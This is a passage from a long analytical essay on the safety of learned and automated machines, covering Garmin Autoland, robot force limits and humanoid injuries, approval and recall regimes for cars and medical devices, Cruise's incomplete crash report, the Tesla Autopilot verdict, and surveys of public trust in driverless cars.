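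Autoland's software is almost certainly conventional, though the evidence is indirect. Regulators had certified Autoland by 2020, before EASA published its approach to learned software, and they still have no agreed way to certify learned software whose failure could be catastrophic. Autoland also has little need for a neural network, because it gets the aircraft's position, the terrain and the runway's location as numbers from instruments and databases and doesn't have to recognise anything in an image.

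Autoland is also easier to test because, like a nuclear shutdown system, it seldom has to act. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 successful trial landings, some of them in a simulator, would show that it fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. It also doesn't need to be as reliable, because a passenger whose pilot has collapsed, like a patient who needs a pacemaker, has hardly any other chance of survival.

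Autoland's first emergency landing in service did not quite fit that description. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots on board. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither was incapacitated. The Air Current explains that Autoland can start after a long enough automatic emergency descent. It apparently started that way here, and the pilots chose to let it land the aircraft.

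So the sign the system used to infer that the pilots might need help also appears when pilots are well. Using it is a reasonable precaution, because lack of oxygen can impair people before they notice. But deciding when to take over is harder to get right than landing. The same difficulty arose with the Accolade pacemaker, whose protective mode caused harm by starting when it shouldn't have.

### Limiting force and speed

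A robot that works among people can be safer if it is too slow or too weak to injure them, whatever its software does. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, takes this approach for robots that share a workspace with people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a thorough revision in February 2025, replacing the 2011 version, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*.

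The revision incorporates an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force of contact for each part of the body. Sustained pressure, for example, is limited to 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the chest, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object. When a technician works within reach of an arm in manual mode, the traditional speed limit is 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, an arm with a moving mass of five kilograms has a kinetic energy of ½ × 5 × 0.25², or about 0.16 joules. At two metres a second it has ten joules, 64 times as much.

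These limits suit learned software because simple sensors and conventional controls can enforce them without information about the robot's task. They make the robot slower and weaker, which is why many factories prefer fast robots behind fences. They also don't prevent every injury from objects the robot holds. A knife can cut with far less than 65 newtons of force, and a slow robot can still pour boiling water on someone.

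They also do not cover a robot falling over. If a 60-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases 60 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 470 joules, nearly 50 times the energy of the fast arm.

### Why the stop button can be dangerous

Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe because brakes then hold the joints still. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so without power it may fall on someone nearby.

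Agility Robotics, the American company that makes Digit, discovered a version of this problem. It had added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed, "creating new risks not previously accounted for" (Agility Robotics, *Built for the Real World*). The company then put a simple safety computer inside the robot to step in if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps power flowing to the motors while the robot slows down (The Robot Report). This is safer, but it works only if the battery, motors and balancing software do, so the robot, like an aircraft in flight, needs working parts to reach a safe state.

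Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, stops, moves away or sits down when someone comes near. Earlier models had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Because those barriers kept people away, the fleet's 65,000 hours of operation are weak evidence about the new model's safety. Even if those hours were fully relevant, they would not rule out one injury every nine days in a warehouse with 150 robots working 16 hours a day.

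*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5 also uses AI to detect people, with cameras and other visual sensors sending data to an onboard Nvidia chip. Agility says a separate software safety control governs the robot's response, but like a safety control in a driverless car, it can respond only to people the sensors detect.

ISO is still developing ISO 25785-1, the standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, at which national members comment on the text. Novanta, a company in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Agility plans to expand in Europe in early 2027, so its robots will probably arrive there before the standard is published.

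The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out homes, surgery, and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers robots outside industry.

### Kicks, falls and complaints

Humanoid robots have already hurt people in public places. In November 2025, one kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, knocking out four teeth. China News Weekly's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) describes two later injuries. In February 2026, a robot in Chengdu left its planned path and knocked over an elderly person, and in June, one in Urumqi kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show. None of the three sites had a solid barrier.

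The museum said the operator caused the accident by misjudging the safe distance and mishandling the robot. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes it to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The museum's account is more specific and comes from people who know how the robot was operated, though they had reasons to blame one employee. In either case, a barrier would probably have prevented the injury.

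Falls and lost balance cause a different sort of accident. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane, narrowly missing technicians. A Unitree G1 fell during a performance and hit a man in the nose as its limbs flailed (Landymore, in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*). Both robots flailed when they were no longer standing. A controller that has learned only to balance may respond with ever stronger movements, so it needs a separate rule for when to stop trying to balance.

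A former safety engineer at Figure AI alleges that the company fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull (OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025)). He also says he found no proper system for reporting incidents or assessing risks (Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*). Figure disputes the claims, and a lawsuit is not evidence that they are true.

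Nobody can calculate an injury rate from these cases, because companies don't publish how many hours humanoids spend near people. Demonstrations can't replace that data. One of Tesla's Optimus robots raised both hands towards its head before falling backwards in Miami in December 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports doubts about how autonomous the robots are. If a person was controlling it remotely, its earlier success at handing out water bottles is weak evidence of what the software can do.

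### Four kinds of expertise

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon specialist who has criticised Waymo's quick fixes, uses the term "embodied AI" for machine learning that acts on the physical world. He says everyone is "struggling with the safety of these devices", and that people who work on them need to know the basics of safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction (Autonomous Vehicle International).

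Judging a robot that opens the front door when asked takes more than one specialist. A safety engineer would notice that an open door lets a toddler reach the road. A security engineer would ask whether a stranger could give the instruction through a window. A machine learning specialist would test whether the robot can tell a toddler from a large doll, and a human factors specialist would ask whether parents might start leaving the robot to watch the child. If the four work separately, the security engineer might require a spoken password that a frightened visitor can't remember during a fire.

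Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies on humanoids and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social questions. Koopman's argument would suggest this imbalance, but the imbalance does not prove that mixed teams build safer robots, which would be hard to test with so little injury data.

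Koopman also wants to redefine safety so that a machine must satisfy several constraints at once, rather than only minimise total risk, according to the outline of his June 2026 talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo. A home robot that prevented ten falls among elderly owners for every child it burned might pass a test of total risk, but it would fail a rule against increasing the danger to children. However, somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and people can miss rules just as they miss hazards.

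## Who checks the machine, who can stop it and who pays

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has approved the design. Outside a clinical trial, an American surgeon can't implant a new pacemaker until the FDA has approved it. But a company can sell a new car in the United States without prior safety approval. The company itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA, the road safety regulator, checks afterwards.

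### Permission first or recall later

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) describes the work of approving a high-risk device such as a pacemaker. The manufacturer submits every study it knows of, a full list of components and an account of its manufacturing methods. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application, about 30 weeks' work for one person. The agency weighs benefit against risk, so it can approve very dangerous devices. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived.

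Most medical devices never go through premarket approval. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices this way and allowed 3,148 onto the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an older product. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court said that reviews by the easier route took an average of 20 hours.

NHTSA's standards for cars cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A driverless car that has a steering wheel and pedals and meets those standards needs no federal permission to use public roads. Some states require a permit, and California requires several. NHTSA can buy cars and test them, investigate suspected defects and order a recall. The National Academies note that the FAA usually gets involved early in a system's development and NHTSA near the end.

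Approval can stop a bad design before it hurts anyone, but only if the reviewers think of the right questions and get honest answers. The FAA approved the 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own staff, and about a third of the high-risk medical devices in one study later had serious recalls. Self-certification lets more faults through at first. For example, nobody outside Waymo was required to examine the 2025 update that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, and the fault was discovered only on the road. But Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are the best available evidence on the safety of driverless cars, and no company could have gathered that much before approval.

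The National Academies want regulators to move away from investigating after accidents. Manufacturers would have to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, and review boards like those that oversee experiments on people would examine their plans. Because the requirement applies to broad use, a small fleet could still gather evidence on the roads first.

### A software change under each set of rules

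A machine that was safe when it was approved may not be safe after an update, so regulators also need rules for changes.

| Machine | Who must agree to a change that affects safety | How it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The aviation authority, if the change is major | A mechanic loads it |
| High-risk implant in the US | The FDA, now or in advance | At a clinic |
| Car in Europe | The approval authority, if the change affects an approved system | Over the air or in a workshop |
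| Car in the US | Nobody | Over the air or in a workshop |

An aircraft maker classifies each software change as minor or major. A minor change can go through procedures that the aviation authority has already accepted, while a major one needs the authority's approval. The Airbus A320 update that left a flight computer vulnerable to cosmic rays must have gone through this process, so the process does not guarantee that an update is safe.

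The maker of an approved implant needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness, and the FDA judges the change by largely the same criteria as the original device. According to *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service report to Congress, a company can sometimes introduce an urgent change that makes a device safer before the FDA has approved it in writing.

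This suits a device that changes every few years better than a neural network whose developers want to retrain it every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to approve changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance issued in December 2024 asks for three things in a plan for an AI-enabled device:

- a list of the changes the company intends to make
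- a protocol that sets out the data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and way of installing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes

Suppose a defibrillator uses a neural network to recognise dangerous heart rhythms. The company's plan for updating it might allow the network to be retrained on recordings from children, provided the new version finds at least 98 per cent of the dangerous rhythms in a fixed set of test recordings and does no worse than before on adults. If the new version passes, the company can install it without another application, but would need one to use the network to diagnose a different disease.

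The FDA reviews the tests in such a plan but not each retrained version. If a new version passes every test but is worse for a group of patients that nobody thought to test, it reaches those patients without further FDA review.

An American carmaker can install new driving software overnight. If it decides that the old software had a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, and the repair counts as a recall even if owners never notice it. In Europe, UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to record every software version and check whether each update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker must get the approval extended before installing the update.

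Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from delaying updates for review. Its cars are in about 2.3 injury crashes a week. Suppose a good update prevents a tenth of those crashes. Delaying it for a three-month review would then allow about three injury crashes that it would have prevented (0.23 × 13 weeks). A bad update that made crashes ten times as frequent for two weeks would cause about 42 extra ones. The review would be worth the delay if at least one update in 14 was that bad and the reviewers always caught it. Most updates are surely less dangerous than that, so a long review of every one would probably do more harm than good. A quick check of the changes most likely to go wrong is easier to justify.

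### 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are one way to find out what goes wrong with medical devices that contain machine learning. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, July 2025) examined 878 such devices that the FDA had cleared between 1997 and March 2024 and found 162 recalls.

| Cause given for the recall | AI-enabled devices | All devices cleared by the same route |
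|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 7% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Process design | 7% | 2% |
| Process control | 7% | 11% |

All 878 devices are in the FDA's middle risk class and reached the market by the easier route. The researchers left out devices that needed premarket approval, so the study contains no pacemakers or implantable defibrillators. They cite earlier work that found that 82 per cent of AI-enabled devices were in radiology and cardiology, where many help doctors read scans and heart recordings. A mistake by one of these devices can still hurt a patient, but a doctor usually sees the output first.

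Devices that consist largely of software can be expected to have more software recalls. The categories also don't separate a network that learned the wrong thing from an ordinary programming error in the code around it. Chen and colleagues write that software changes contribute substantially to the recalls, but their own table lists only seven of the 162 (4 per cent) under design changes or poor control of changes. Some of the 37 recalls still under investigation may belong there too. Those 37 are a large share to have no known cause. It would matter a great deal if companies were finding failures of learned software harder to explain, but the study doesn't establish whether they were.

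### Investigators who don't write the rules

In the United States, the NTSB leads the investigation of air crashes. It is independent of the FAA, which approves aircraft, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. France's BEA and Australia's ATSB work in a similar way. Their job is to prevent the next accident, not to decide who should pay, and American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil trials for damages, so people have less reason to hide things from investigators.

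Air accident investigators have their own evidence. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, kept searching for Air France 447's recorders until it recovered them from the Atlantic seabed two years after the crash. A driverless car records far more data than an airliner, but the company holds it.

The NTSB investigates some road crashes too, but it can only make recommendations. After a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, the NTSB asked six carmakers to prevent such systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for and to get better at detecting whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla did not respond, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

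The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for implants. Manufacturers must tell the FDA if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The manufacturer also usually examines the failed device. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Both reporting requirements rely on companies to describe their own failures accurately.

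### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, and Cruise later said the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. The taxi therefore pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

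Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told the authorities, and filed the resulting report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident. They planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

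| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended just before the taxi hit her, and nothing about the dragging |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed before that part; a full copy later the same day |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | A video over a poor connection, and no spoken account of the dragging |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |

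The Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had played only part of the video for its staff, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the whole video, but a forensic review could not establish which version the department saw. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and didn't interview any regulators, so its view that Cruise's staff meant to disclose everything deserves some caution.

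On 3 October Cruise sent NHTSA a report, using a form that asked what happened before, during and after the crash. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that the report left out the dragging, and that Cruise didn't correct this in a second report ten days after the crash, even though NHTSA had the full video by then.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The company stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) quotes Quinn Emanuel's finding of "a fundamental misapprehension" of what Cruise owed the public. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and to meet certain conditions for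 three years. Prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks them. Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.

The fines were trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. A state agency did far more damage by taking away Cruise's permit. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis and moved what was left of Cruise into its work on driver assistance. It cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason, but Cruise had been trying to rebuild its service since the crash.

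The software fault was serious, but companies can correct faults like it. Regulators couldn't judge whether Cruise had corrected this one while they doubted its account of what had happened. California used the same power in November 2026 to keep Waymo off the state's freeways. That restriction was much narrower than the one on Cruise, and the dispute was about the cars' behaviour rather than hidden facts.

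### Twenty-three strikeouts

A regulator can stop a machine, but it doesn't compensate the people the machine has hurt. In the United States, injured people usually have to sue for compensation.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot capped the car's speed at 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

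McGee accepted that he was responsible for the driving. He would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at that speed. But the court's order also includes facts unfavorable to Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, yet it sounded no warning and did not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere.

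In three months of owning his Tesla, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver has ignored its warnings. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded all this but did little about it.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which makes Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that this was the first verdict by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, and that the judge refused to overturn it in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, but no ruling on the appeal had appeared by early December.

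Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the appeal court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, makes the broader case for Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims' lawyers had argued that the car should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that none of this was standard in 2019, that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause needless stops, and that punishing a company for leaving out extra safety features will discourage it from offering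 any.

The point about needless braking is good, since all designers of automatic braking face the same trade-off. The rest is weaker, because the NTSB had recommended limits on where such systems work, and better monitoring of drivers, well before McGee's crash. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. It would not have switched on where McGee was driving. He might still have dropped his phone and crashed, as the victims' own expert conceded, which is presumably one reason the jury gave him most of the blame.

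A driverless taxi has no driver to bear two-thirds of the responsibility, as McGee did. If a software error causes a crash, nearly all the blame will fall on the companies that made and operate the taxi, unless another road user contributed to the crash.

### Why a pacemaker patient may be unable to sue

Someone hurt by an approved implant is in a much weaker legal position than someone hurt by a Tesla. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label warned against using it in arteries like his and against inflating it above eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel survived after emergency surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

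The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2008, by eight votes to one. A 1976 law bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for a device. The Court reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements, because the manufacturer must make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. If a jury found the design unsafe, the state would in effect be requiring a different one.

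Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules, for example by building a device that differs from the approved design, though the Congressional Research Service found that lower courts disagreed about which claims qualify. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2009 and 2010 to reverse the decision, but none became law. The decision doesn't protect makers of devices that came through the easier route, because the FDA reviews those devices for equivalence and not directly for safety. This includes the makers of the 878 devices in the recall study.

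Supporters of the rule argue that the FDA considers everyone a device might help, whereas a jury sees one person the device has injured. Opponents reply that the FDA depends on what manufacturers tell it, and that lawsuits can uncover information the regulator never saw. The Tesla case supports the point about lawsuits. Electrek reports that the judge penalised Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist.

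Each argument is persuasive for a different kind of risk. If the FDA knew about a danger and accepted it for the sake of the benefit, a jury has little reason to second-guess that decision. That reasoning doesn't apply to a fault nobody had noticed before approval, such as weak batteries sending Accolade pacemakers into Safety Mode. Patients with those pacemakers would still probably have to show that the manufacturer broke a federal rule.

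Approval gives no such general protection in other industries. Under American vehicle law, meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a carmaker from ordinary liability. Boeing had FAA approval for the 737 MAX, but in 2021 it accepted liability to the families of those who died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

### The law in December 2026

The United States still has no federal approval process for driving software, but under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a self-driving vehicle before anyone can use it as one. A named company then answers for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives while it is driving itself. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt. These offences would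 have covered much of what Cruise did. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Under a separate law from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. Most of the 2024 system is not yet working, and the government has said it is aiming for the second half of 2027.

The European Union also requires approval before sale, for cars as well as aircraft. Private organisations designated by governments assess high-risk medical devices. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according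 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in medical devices. Cars and aircraft remain under their own approval laws, and the EU is to add the Act's requirements to those laws over time.

Europe's liability rules are changing sooner. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned the proposed directive on AI liability that the National Academies mention, but member states must apply a broader directive on defective products from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers responsible for their updates as well as for what they originally sold. A court can order a manufacturer to hand over evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so anyone hurt by an older car will have to rely on rules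 from 1985.

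## What the public trusts, and why

Waymo's taxis are in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, yet most Americans think a person is the safer driver. In YouGov's May poll of 1,112 adult citizens, *Driverless Cars* (2026), 65 per cent thought it safer to ride with an average driver, and 7 per cent chose a driverless car. For a pedestrian crossing the street, 61 per cent thought a human driver was safer and 11 per cent chose a driverless car, although Waymo's cars have hurt far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have over the same distance.

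The poll didn't name a company, and Waymo is the only American robotaxi service whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. A well-informed person could therefore doubt "driverless cars" in general. But many people probably have only a vague idea of what they are judging. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that only 58 per cent of 2,898 vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation.

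### Fear, comfort and willingness

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The first two figures come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), and the third is from Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The next three are from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and the last is from F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The 2025 survey covered 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. If the 2024 survey was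 about as large, the drop from 66 to 61 could be due to chance.

Pew's survey is larger and more recent. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Seventy-one per cent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, and 7 per cent said extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). The margin of error is 1.6 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

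People respond less negatively when asked whether they would try a self-driving taxi. In July 2025, Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) asked 1,542 adults how likely they would be to try a service "such as Waymo" if it was available, and 56 per cent said they were unlikely to. Some people would evidently try a ride they expect to find uncomfortable.

Public trust in driverless cars has not risen as their safety record has improved. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Gallup polls from 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47 to 58 per cent, while the share who chose all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28 to 19 per cent. In those seven years, Waymo's cars went from almost no driverless miles to more than 100 million.

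Attitudes show some signs of recent change. In an earlier edition of YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 19 per cent expected the cars to improve road safety and 39 per cent expected them to harm it. By May 2026 the figures were 28 and 32 per cent. However, JD Power's index of confidence has stayed at 39 out of 100 since 2024. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* finds that 73 per cent of Britons are uneasy about them, the most of any country in the study.

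### People who have taken a ride

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. The table adds two surveys to Pew's. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026, and ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis* reports an older JD Power study.

| Survey | Answer counted | Riders | Comparison group |
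|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% of non-riders |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% of non-riders |
| ITS Digest | Confident about riding | 76% | 20% of the general public |

These gaps do not prove that a ride changes people's minds, because people who already like the idea are more likely to take one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7 per cent of adults had ridden, so comfortable riders make up about 5 per cent of all adults and comfortable non-riders another 20 per cent. The figures would look the same if riding had no effect, but one in five of the people who were already comfortable had tried it, compared with about one in 40 of everyone else. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving free rides to randomly chosen people and surveying them before and after.

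Non-riders in cities with robotaxis are a better test than riders, because they didn't choose to ride. JD Power found 34 per cent of them confident, against 20 per cent of the general public. In a 2026 survey that InsideEVs describes, about 30 per cent of parents in Waymo's service areas said they would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere. But cities with robotaxis may have had more enthusiasts before the service began.

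Familiarity may do less than expected to make people trust driverless cars. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo's cars had driven 67 million miles by the end of June. Only 9 per cent considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. Yet 23 per cent considered them safe from harassment or crime, against 17 per cent for an Uber or Lyft with a driver, and the difference was larger among women. Residents distinguish between these dangers, even if the crash record has had little influence on their views.

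Other people's opinions may affect willingness to use self-driving cars more than personal experience does. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) analysed whether people in 17 countries intended to use cars that drive themselves but may need the driver to take over. Social influence was the strongest overall predictor, and differences in experience were secondary. Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't establish cause and effect.

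### After a crash or a recall

The share of US drivers who told AAA they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose by ten points after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Human drivers kill about 100 people a day in the United States without a similar rise in fear. However, they average about 90 million miles per death, and Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles in total. The reaction was not unreasonable, because the crash was evidence that Uber's cars were dangerous. People may have applied that evidence too readily to other companies' cars.

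After the two 737 MAX crashes, people distrusted the aircraft much more than they distrusted flying. Boeing's own research, reported by the *New York Times* in December 2019, found that 40 per cent of regular fliers were unwilling to fly on the MAX. World airline traffic still grew by about 4 per cent in 2019. In January 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, an AP-NORC poll found that 71 per cent of Americans considered air travel safe. The travel site Kayak meanwhile recorded a fifteenfold rise in use of a filter that lets customers avoid the MAX. Passengers could reject one model and keep flying because they had others to choose from, and because regulators had grounded the MAX until Boeing changed it.

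A patient with a recalled implant can't easily switch to another model. Small studies have generally found that patients with recalled defibrillators are about as anxious or depressed as other defibrillator patients. Replacing a device out of distrust can do more harm than the fault itself. Gould and Krahn (2006) studied 2,915 Canadian patients whose defibrillators were under a safety warning. Doctors replaced 533 of the devices early. Complications led to another operation in 31 of those patients, and two died. Only three of the 2,915 patients had the kind of malfunction described in the warning, and none of them was harmed. Doctors could not have known that in advance, and some of the devices they removed might have failed later. But recall notices present the device's risk much more prominently than the risk of surgery to replace it.

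### Chosen, imposed and dreaded risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out which risks society accepts by comparing each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefits. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as electric power. The average American driver's rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Dividing that by 1,000 would give 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for an imposed machine, which is stricter than any official target for driverless cars.

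Starr assumed that people accept the risks they currently live with. But when Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people directly, most considered many existing risks too high. The factor of 1,000 also doesn't apply well to pedestrians, who have no more choice about human drivers than about driverless cars.

Recent surveys give mixed support to the idea that consent matters. JD Power's respondents were most comfortable with self-driving vehicles that carried goods, but only 16 per cent were comfortable sharing the road with a self-driving truck. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 25 per cent were comfortable riding alone in a driverless car and nearly as many, 22 per cent, were comfortable walking or cycling near one, although riding in one is more often a choice. These questions measure unease, though, and someone can feel equally uneasy about two risks and still object more to the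 imposed one.

The psychologist Paul Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explain much of how people see a hazard. One is dread, which combines lack of control, the possibility of many deaths at once and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. In a study Slovic described in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed annual deaths closely, put it twentieth and motor vehicles first.

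A driverless taxi is new and its passenger has no control, so Slovic's work would predict more fear than the death toll alone justifies. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over those years, while comfort with robotaxis fell. Familiarity may explain the difference. Train passengers have never had control, and a train on its own track encounters far fewer situations than a car does.

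### Five times safer or a hundred

Experiments give very different answers about how much safer than people a machine should be, sometimes from the same data. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, some for human-driven cars and some for self-driving ones. They fitted a curve to each set of answers and estimated that self-driving cars had to be four to five times safer than human-driven ones to be tolerated by as many people. But for half the respondents to consider the risk of self-driving cars broadly acceptable, it had to be about one-hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

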